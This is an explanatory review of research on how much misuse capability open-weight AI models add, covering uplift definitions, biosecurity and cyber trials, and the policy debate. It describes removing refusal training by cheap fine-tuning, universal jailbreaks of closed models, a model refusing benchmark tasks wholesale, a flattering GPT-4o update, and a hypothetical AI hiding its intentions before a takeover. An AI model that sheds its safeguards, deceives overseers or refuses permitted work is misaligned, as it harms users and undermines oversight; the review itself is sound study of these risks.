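# What studies have found about the misuse capability that open-weight AI models add

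## What it means to measure added capability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it. The Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi families are examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers its developer controls, and people can use it only through a service where the developer can monitor requests and refuse them. Since 2023 researchers and governments have argued over whether publishing weights gives criminals, terrorists and propagandists abilities they would otherwise lack. Such people can certainly get the models, but it is harder to establish how much better they do with one than with a search engine or an older model. The answer depends a good deal on how researchers set up the comparison.

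### Open-weight and closed models

Training is the expensive part of making a model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put the computing cost of Meta's Llama 2 family at around $6 million. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free. Running a large model still takes powerful hardware, rented or owned, but the hardware requirements are falling. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two linked desktop computers.

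"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". In the lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert, a researcher who builds such models, reserves "open source" for models published with their training data and code. Few models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none met the standard definition's requirement on training data. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and retrain it.

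Developers try to stop their models from helping with harmful tasks, mainly through refusal training, which trains a model further on examples of declining dangerous requests. For closed models, they also filter questions and answers, and they can suspend the accounts of people who break the rules. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why little of this protection remains once a model's weights are published. The filters are separate programs, so anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Refusal training is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can undo it with further training, called fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can remove any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make this laborious. Thousands of text models altered in this way are already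 in circulation. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users did this while adapting a model for harmless purposes.

Removing a model's refusals changes what it will do without adding to its knowledge. Some developers have therefore tried to keep dangerous material out of the training data, with mixed results so far. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, and another, on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, in which it did not work.

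Publication is also permanent. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but developers have trouble enforcing it and do not see what people do with the copies. Kapoor and colleagues note that this is true even when a user rents computing from a general cloud provider. Only companies that specialise in hosting models know which model a customer is running.

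Open-weight models have changed a great deal since the first misuse studies, many of which tested Llama 2, released in July 2023, or Llama 3, released in April 2024. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it about three months behind the best closed model. The strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. Other current releases include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z AI, Muse Spark Open, and Beam 1.0 from Reflection. These models differ widely in capability. *开放权重模型比较*, an online comparison of open-weight models by Artificial Analysis, gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on a general capability index, GLM-5.3 32 and Beam 18.

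### Uplift and the internet-only control

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success, speed or quality at a harmful task when they have the model, compared with a stated alternative. That alternative is the comparator. If the comparator is the internet alone, and the outcome is plain success or failure, the definition becomes a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with model and internet) − P(success with internet only)

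Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers recruit 200 people with a little scientific training and give them all a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. Everyone may use the internet. A coin toss decides who may also use the model, and it puts 100 people in each group. Because chance made the groups, they should be alike in skill and motivation, and a large difference in results can be put down to the model. Twenty people with the model succeed, against ten without it. The uplift is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. (A trial of this size has at best an even chance of detecting a difference that big, a matter of statistical power.)

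About ten of the twenty people who succeeded with the model would have succeeded without it, so only about ten of the successes can be credited to the model. The success rate doubled, but a rise from one in a thousand to two in a thousand is also a doubling, with an uplift of only a tenth of a percentage point. It is therefore useful to report both the ratio and the difference in percentage points.

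Showing that a model gives correct answers about something dangerous does little to establish how much capability it adds, because the answers bear only on what someone can do with the model, not on what they could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of open models that produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics. The same information is on the public internet, so two researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same output if only one of them subtracts what people could already find there.

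Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. It also reports that OpenAI has used the word for one model version's improvement over another, with no human in the comparison. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI did not improve people's performance.

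The group without the model is the internet-only control. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, gave its control group a traditional search engine. Keeping AI away from a control group is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now have AI built into them and that control participants can consult a commercial chatbot at home in the evening. If 30 of the 100 control participants in the invented trial secretly used a chatbot as good as the model under test, about 13 of the group would succeed instead of 10, and the measured uplift would shrink from ten points to seven. That result would understate what AI adds to an internet without AI, but hardly anyone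 uses such an internet any more, so whether it is an error depends on the purpose of the trial.

Uplift also depends on who is using the model. An expert who would succeed nine times in ten without a model has little room to improve, and a complete beginner may fail even with one. Gupta and colleagues therefore set both a minimum and a maximum level of education for most of their participants. For the biological tasks, these participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. Results from that group are weak evidence of how much a trained microbiologist would gain.

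### Choosing the comparator

The internet is only one possible baseline, so the table extends the invented example to people who have other tools. The closed case is the same new model, offered only through its developer's service with the safeguards in place.

| What the person has besides the internet | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No AI model | 10% |
| An older open-weight model | 16% |
| The new model as a closed service | 12% |
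| The new model's weights, with safeguards removed | 20% |

The new open-weight model adds ten percentage points compared with the internet alone, which measures the effect of AI. It adds four compared with the older open-weight model, which measures the effect of one more release, and eight compared with the closed version of itself, which measures the effect of openness. A critic of the release could quote ten and a defender four, and both would have calculated correctly.

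The figure for the closed service depends on how well its safeguards hold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. If such attackers raised the closed figure in the table from 12% to 18%, openness would add two percentage points instead of eight, even though the open-weight model had not changed.

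The decision whether to publish also depends on the older open-weight model, which a person who cannot get the new weights can still download. His chance of success without the release is therefore at least 16%, and the release can add at most four points for him, whatever the comparison with the closed service suggests. Four points is the right figure for judging this release alone. But the older model had already added six points to the internet when it came out, so the right figure for judging how far AI has changed what a malicious person can do is ten. If each release in a long run were compared only with the one before, every step could look nearly harmless while the total gain over the internet kept growing.

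Researchers often leave out the comparison needed to measure added capability. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven analyses of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that the six were not necessarily wrong, but were insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models.

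Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk that exists without it. Even a well-measured uplift doesn't establish marginal risk, because defences also affect how much harm results. If an email filter catches fraudulent messages whoever or whatever wrote them, a model that helps people write more of them may add little harm. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask analysts to set out the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences before estimating what open models add, and then to consider how easily defenders could adapt.

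### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about misuse ranges from multiple-choice tests to crime records, and knowledge tests are the furthest from real harm. Testers ask a model questions on a subject such as virology or computer security and count the right answers. These tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, and a low score is a fair sign that the model has little to offer, provided the testers worked hard to get its best performance (called elicitation). A high score is less informative. Paskov and colleagues observe that these tests often leave out the user, and that benchmarks alone predict real effects poorly. Knowledge tests also don't measure either of the two probabilities in the uplift formula.

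In an autonomous task test, the model must carry out a task, usually with software tools and no human help. Security researchers use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden string, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing a whole attack of many steps. A success suggests that someone with very little skill could get as far just by running the model. These tests resemble real cyberattacks fairly closely because both take place on computers, though a test network may lack the defenders that a real one has. For biological weapons, autonomous task tests cover only the work that can be done on a computer.

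Experts also red-team models, which means probing them for dangerous answers. Gupta and colleagues consider this useful for proving that a dangerous capability exists, but note that it cannot by itself show whether non-experts in general would do better with the model than without it. To find that out, researchers need to compare people who use the model with a control group who don't.

In most human trials of the riskiest tasks, participants only write a plan, which specialists then grade. Gupta and colleagues divided their participants into three groups. One used search alone, one used the model from the start, and one wrote a plan with search on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This design separates the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. Reviewers who did not know which group a plan came from scored its accuracy and completeness and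 estimated its likelihood of success. The model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological threats. If the researchers had judged the quality of the answers without a control group, they could easily have reported a much wider danger.

Trials like these are usually fairly small. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists about 16 human uplift studies, on subjects from biology to software engineering, and found a median of 110 participants. The specialists expected three of the studies never to be made public because of security or commercial secrecy. A paper trial of any size measures only plans. A grader can miss a step that would go wrong in practice, and someone who writes a good plan may not know how to handle the equipment.

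Wet-lab trials, in which participants physically carry out biological work with harmless materials, test that last part. They catch failures of technique that no written plan reveals, but they are slow and expensive, and what counts as success depends on the attacker the researchers have in mind. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, argues that such work should give up formal hypothesis testing and instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. This has some merit while trials remain small, because watching where people get stuck can explain a result in a way that a success rate cannot. But a description does not provide a number for the uplift formula, and regulators deciding on a release will probably want one.

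Records of actual misuse are the most direct evidence of harm, because the harm has already happened. They include criminal cases, reports from companies that monitor their own services, and counts of abusive material found online. These records have no control group, so evidence that a fraudster used a model shows that he found it worth using, but not whether he would have managed without it. Developers of open-weight models also have no usage logs to search for abuse, as developers of closed models do, so developers have the least evidence about the models that cause the most concern. Evidence sometimes turns up elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Özcan and colleagues, writing in mid-2025, knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned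 against taking that as proof of safety.

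## Three readings of the evidence

No catastrophe is known to have resulted from open-weight models, but people still disagree about their risks. Some researchers conclude that open language models have added little to what malicious people could already do. Others think that the studies behind this conclusion understate the danger. Several developers, when deciding whether to publish a particular model, ask only what it would add to the open-weight models that people can already download. A person could consistently hold more than one of these views, believing, for instance, that open models have added little so far but that next year's will add a great deal.

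### Open language models have added little

Kapoor and colleagues gave this view its most careful statement in 2024, and Nathan Lambert has gone on defending a version of it as the models have improved. Their combined case runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of the dangerous information that a language model can supply was already public, and attackers already had other tools.
2. Information is seldom what stops an attacker. The hard steps lie outside the model, in handling materials, getting past defences or reaching victims.
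3. People have predicted waves of harm from open language models since 2019, and the waves have not come.

If all of this is true, publishing the weights of a language model changes little, and those who want to restrict publication should first produce evidence of added harm.

Computer security is an example of what Kapoor and colleagues mean by existing tools. Attackers were automating the search for software flaws long before language models could help. They had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it fails, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. A language model that finds flaws therefore adds to attackers' capability only where it does better than these tools.

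On biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier, and that society might do better to intervene at later stages. Lambert (2026) makes a similar point about hacking in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* The research group Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert observes that an attacker would still have to get victims to such a page, so finding the flaw is one step among several.

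Lambert also counts computing power among the obstacles. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and people began to ask what would happen if an open-weight equivalent appeared. Lambert replied in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects. He guessed that running a model of that size would take about a hundred specialised chips, at around $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can get that many chips than can download a file. This obstacle may not last, because Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is small enough to run on two desktop computers, has about a tenth as many weights as Lambert assumed for Mythos.

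The Interconnects essay also argues from history. Commentators described open-weight models as extremely dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, and again in 2023, when it released GPT-4, but both scares passed. Many people had expected disinformation to become a reason for withholding text models somewhere between those two, but Lambert thinks other bottlenecks prevented this. He later argued that even an open-weight Mythos would have sped up existing trouble without causing a disaster, and cited the quiet first weeks of GLM-5.3, which he considers equally capable. By the end of October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures, he still largely held this view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works. Two past scares are limited evidence, and GPT-2 and GPT-4 were much weaker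 than current models.

Some writers think it reasonable to wait for harm to appear before restricting anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes this view of criminals who hack people with open-weight models, even if the damage ran to billions of dollars. It makes an exception for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would call for action in advance because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

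Kapoor and colleagues' own conclusion was more about the quality of the evidence than the size of the danger. They examined seven analyses, each of a different kind of misuse, and checked each one for the six steps of their method, from identifying the threat to stating uncertainties and assumptions. The table lists the steps they found wholly absent. They marked some of the others as partly done.

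| Kind of misuse | Steps wholly absent from the analysis |
|---|---|
| Targeted phishing emails | Existing defences; evidence of marginal risk; uncertainties and assumptions |
| Cyberattacks | Existing risk; evidence of marginal risk; uncertainties and assumptions |
| Disinformation | Existing defences; evidence of marginal risk |
| Biological weapons | Existing risk; evidence of marginal risk; ease of defence; uncertainties and assumptions |
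| Voice-cloning scams | None |
| Sexual imagery made without consent | Existing defences; uncertainties and assumptions |
| Child sexual abuse material | None |

The four analyses without any evidence of marginal risk all dealt mainly with text or code, while the three on cloned voices and sexual imagery had at least some. However, the table grades only seven papers, one for each subject, so better evidence could have existed elsewhere.

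Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases of their own. For the automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to the systems they protect. Closed models might not hinder attackers much either, because searching for flaws is ordinary security work and a developer would struggle to tell a criminal's request from a legitimate one. They stated that their judgment assumes defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models will not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Those who think the studies understate the danger doubt these assumptions.

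Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in the other case, sexual imagery altered or generated without the subject's consent. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and once somebody shares the altered model, making such images takes much less skill than using Photoshop. Many such models run on a phone or a laptop. Lambert agrees that image models have crossed a red line, so the claim that openness has added little applies only to language models.

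Even Casper and colleagues, who are trying to make open-weight models safer, accept part of this. They say it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones.

### The studies understate the danger

Biosecurity researchers, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and others have each made part of the opposing case. The combined case is that a finding of little or no uplift is reassuring only if the testers used a model as capable and as compliant as the one an attacker would have, and gave people enough time to learn to use it. On this view, many studies did not meet those conditions. Capability is also rising quickly, so even a correct finding goes out of date. And since nobody can recall published weights, a mistaken decision to publish is permanent. Weak evidence of harm should therefore not count as permission to release a model.

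OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had been estimating the harm of open-weight releases from how often the published model refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would fine-tune the model to stop it refusing, and might then train it further in the dangerous subject. Refusals also interfere with measurement, because a model that refuses can score low whatever its skill. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. The open-weight GLM-5.2, by contrast, refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work with both peaceful and harmful uses).

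Time limits can also lead a study to underestimate capability. One group in Amazon's CBRN study had the model only on the second day, while an attacker could spend months learning what a model does well and where it makes mistakes.

The evidence on speed comes mainly from AISI. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it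 cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could secure their software. When Anthropic announced the project, it warned that such capabilities would soon reach people who might not use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Lambert cites that passage as an example of exaggerated language. Both have a stake in the question, since Anthropic sells closed models and Lambert builds open ones.

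In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine offensive capabilities to well-meaning users. If he is right, their warning supports strengthening defences quickly more than it supports withholding any one model.

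The main early statement in biology came from Gopal, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues (2023), who asked in their study's title whether releasing the weights of future language models would give many people access to pandemic agents. Kapoor and colleagues graded the study in the biological row of their table, and their criticism that it did not measure marginal risk seems fair. But Gopal and colleagues asked about future models, and comparing a 2023 model with the internet would answer only part of that question.

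More recently, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested pre-release versions of a new model and concluded that the potential of such models to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". Trials that recruit people with little training cannot rule out such help to experts. SecureBio was not writing specifically about open-weight models, and its concern applies to them only if they reach the same level.

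This view depends more on irreversibility than on any single test result. Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (general methods of getting round safeguards) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can repair a closed model after such a discovery, whereas AISI describes the open-weight release of models with dangerous capabilities as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important.

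The possible scale of the harm also affects how much proof it is sensible to demand. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that publishing the weights of models capable enough to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. That figure is an average over possible outcomes. A 1% annual chance of an attack that killed ten million people would produce the same figure, even though nobody would die in most years. The estimate is one writer's judgement and no experiment supports it, but someone who accepts it can agree that no harm has yet appeared and still oppose publication. Society may be able to respond to hacking as losses mount, whereas the first visible harm from a pandemic could be most of the harm. The essay also grants that open-weight models may reduce still larger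 dangers from AI by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of the technology.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders benefit from them too. The Next Web cites Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks such benefits are overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

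The weakness of this position is that almost no result could refute it. If a study finds no uplift, a critic can say that the model was too old, the participants had too little time or the testers did not try hard enough. The position is most useful when its holders commit to a prediction. Lambert thinks they have in effect done so on cyberattacks, by forecasting that current open-weight models would cause substantial harm of a kind not seen before AI.

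### A release should be judged against existing open models

OpenAI took this approach in 2025 when deciding whether to publish gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that a developer cannot meaningfully intervene once an open-weight model is out, so they gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology. They compared gpt-oss with open and closed models already available.

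As with the four-point gain in the invented example, the reasoning seems to be that a malicious person who is denied the new model can still use an older one. If the older one is about as capable, withholding the new model prevents very little harm, and legitimate users lose whatever benefits it would have brought. The argument relies on the fact that other developers cannot recall the weights they have already released. The inability to recall weights is also the main reason others give for caution.

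Other companies have reasoned in the same way. Reflection compared its model Beam with a group of open models and judged that publishing it would have a limited effect (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Meta published a model for writing and analysing computer code after deciding that it posed no frontier risks beyond those "present in the current AI ecosystem" (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* endorses this reasoning for models that only reproduce cheap and accessible capabilities, but adds that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm will follow, because users can fine-tune the model afterwards.

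The fullest defence is *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which Thinking Machines explains why it published Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company explains that models at least as strong in the dangerous subjects were already available to download, and that defenders already had to cope with them. But it calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling might make existing capabilities easier to use, for instance by handling images and sound or by being easy to customise. The argument needs this second check because two models with equal test scores may not be equally useful to someone with little skill.

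The comparison is easiest to pass for a developer whose models are some way behind the leaders. Beam is well below Kimi K3.1 Pro in general capability, so Reflection was unlikely to find a large added risk. The developer of the strongest open-weight model has no equally capable open-weight model to compare it with. Thinking Machines accepts that its assessment will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

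The main objection is that every release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and ask developers to consider absolute risk as well. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI's approach relies on a standard that keeps changing and on the company's internal frameworks.

### Where the views part on the facts

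Some of this disagreement is about how cautious to be about an uncertain but irreversible danger, and no experiment will resolve that. Much of the rest depends on four factual questions.

One question is whether attackers mostly lack knowledge or practical skill. If a would-be bioterrorist fails because he cannot handle cells or equipment, a model that explains the theory gives him little help, as Kapoor and colleagues suspect. But the two overlap. A model that can work out why an experiment failed provides some of the help an experienced colleague would, and developers now test models for such tacit knowledge, which people normally acquire by doing the work. The distinction is weaker still in hacking, because a model with the right software tools can carry out some of the steps itself. Wet-lab trials and cyber ranges provide the most direct evidence on this question.

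It is also unclear whether the tests could have detected a real effect. Someone who thinks open models have added little may read a null result as showing no uplift, while a critic will suspect that the trial had too few participants. A task can also be so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without the model, which hides any difference between the groups (a floor effect). How small an effect a trial needs to detect depends on the harm. A trial of a few hundred people could not detect a rise in the success rate from one in a million to two in a million, but that rise might still matter a great deal for an attack that could kill millions.

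The views also rest on different assumptions about what attackers use. If criminals are content with closed services, older software or no AI at all, the capability of the best open-weight model overstates its effect on crime. If they prefer open-weight models because no company is watching, companies' records of misuse will miss them. A low number of recorded cases would be consistent with either account. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. They did know of dark-web advertisements for tools said to help with it, but could not tell whether these relied on open models. The case for comparing a release with existing open models also assumes that a malicious person who is denied the new model would switch to an older one and do about as well.

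The last question is whether results on old models carry over to new ones. Kapoor and colleagues wrote when Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model, and they expected the marginal risk to change as models and defences developed. If an old model gave people substantial uplift compared with the internet, a stronger successor will probably give them at least as much, unless defences have improved. But a null result on the old model doesn't rule out uplift from its successor. Researchers can partly anticipate new open-weight models by testing closed ones, since AISI's estimate implies that open-weight models will reach a similar level of cyber capability within about half a year. That works only while the gap stays roughly the same, and AISI does not know whether it will.

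## Biological weapons: trials with human participants

The main disagreement about biological weapons is whether a model helps an untrained person more than the internet does. In recent studies, models have helped beginners a lot with computer tasks, but the gains in the laboratory have been small or uncertain. Almost all of this evidence comes from closed models.

### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

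*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest of these studies and the only one that clearly gave people an open-weight model. It describes a hackathon in the Boston area with 17 participants, who ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They played bioterrorists who were open about their aims, and tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus partly because its modern descendants have given most people some immunity, which makes it a poor weapon today.

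Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2 side by side and could also search the web. One was Meta's standard version, and outside developers had fine-tuned the other, for about $200, to answer without refusing. Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 more training the fine-tuned version on virology papers, which made no noticeable difference. They had privately listed the key information needed for each of several ways of getting the virus, and they checked the participants' chats against the list.

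No participant collected everything needed for any of these routes in one to three hours, although one came very close. The standard model refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered model nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant said the altered model was much more helpful.

The study compared a model that refused with one that did not, so it measured the effect of removing safeguards. The person who came close might have done just as well with a search engine, but the study had no internet-only group to test this. The researchers also tried the altered model themselves and found that it could take a user through the easiest route in half an hour, provided the user could recognise and ignore its wrong answers. That is hard for a beginner, and the participants lost considerable time to invented facts and citations. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing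 the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. Their hackathon is good evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply, but the claim that later models would supply what Llama 2 lacked was a forecast.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND red-team study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), included the missing control group. About 36 people with varying levels of expertise worked in small teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. The models had their safeguards in place and sometimes refused to help. Teams had up to seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task, far more than an afternoon's hackathon allows.

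Judges rated the viability of each plan on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, plans made with a model scored on average 0.22 points lower than those made with the internet alone. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Teams with one of the models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. RAND concluded that the models' troubling output generally mirrored what was readily available online.

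No team produced a workable plan, as the news site DailyAI reported, so the study could not show a model improving one. RAND also warned that its results were sensitive to who was in each team, a limitation highlighted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A separate team that concentrated on getting round the models' safeguards scored highest. Its members may simply have been good researchers, and one team is weak evidence, but their situation was the closest to that of someone with an open-weight model that never refuses.

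OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published in the same month as RAND's trial, describes a larger one. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, a closed model. Participants worked individually on five written tasks covering successive stages in creating a biological threat. Specialists then scored the answers without knowing which participants had used the model.

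On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The model saved no time, and OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift". Only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so either their expertise or the different model could explain their larger gains. Completeness may also have risen partly because language models write at length, whereas a person searching the web may find a detail and not record it.

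None of these gains was statistically significant, and people disagreed about how much that mattered. A researcher who makes twenty comparisons can expect about one to pass the usual 5% test by luck, even if the model has no effect. OpenAI had measured several outcomes, so it applied a stricter test to correct for this. It acknowledged that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome assessed. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, thought the correction made a worrying result look reassuring. Such corrections are standard when the main concern is a false alarm, but in a safety test, missing a real danger may be the worse mistake. OpenAI itself saw problems with relying on statistical significance alone.

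OpenAI also set a score that would count as dangerous, eight out of ten for accuracy, and compared how many people in each group reached it. More people with GPT-4 reached it on almost every task, but again the differences were not significant. OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase would be meaningful.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that both organisations might have overstated their findings. RAND had said that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but it had only examined the writing of plans. That criticism is fair, because participants in both studies did no laboratory work.

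### Beginners on computer tasks

Two years later, results on tasks without lab work were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer coding and design problems, each under only one of those two conditions, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

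The participants could switch between models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. All the models that Zhang and colleagues name in their text are closed. They also mention "a range of other models", which may or may not have included open-weight ones.

Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large gain, to about three and a half times the accuracy without them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The beginners with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

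On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, the beginners scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. Specialists who used the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the beginners scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, and the specialists scored 31.0%. The beginners with models beat the specialists on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the beginners had up to an hour and a half, so the result does not show that a beginner with a chatbot is as capable as a virologist. The two groups of beginners had the same amount of time, so the comparison between them does not have this problem.

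The exception was a long exercise in virology design, where the internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to contribute because participants needed to read the paper rather than search for information. The instructions for one part accidentally left out a required section, which makes the finding a little less reliable, but the explanation is plausible. It also suggests that some of the gains elsewhere came from finding the right source quickly.

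About 90% of the participants with access to models did not indicate in their comments that safeguards were hard to overcome. If the safeguards on closed services are this easy to overcome, an equally capable open-weight model would add little beyond what those services already provide for this kind of work. But the participants were answering test questions, which look more like ordinary science than an attacker's requests would, and some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

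### Beginners in the laboratory

The pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was an early test of whether this kind of help still works with real equipment. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a task that took about three days. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use the closed model ChatGPT o1. One person in the internet-only group and three in the ChatGPT group completed the task on the first attempt. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

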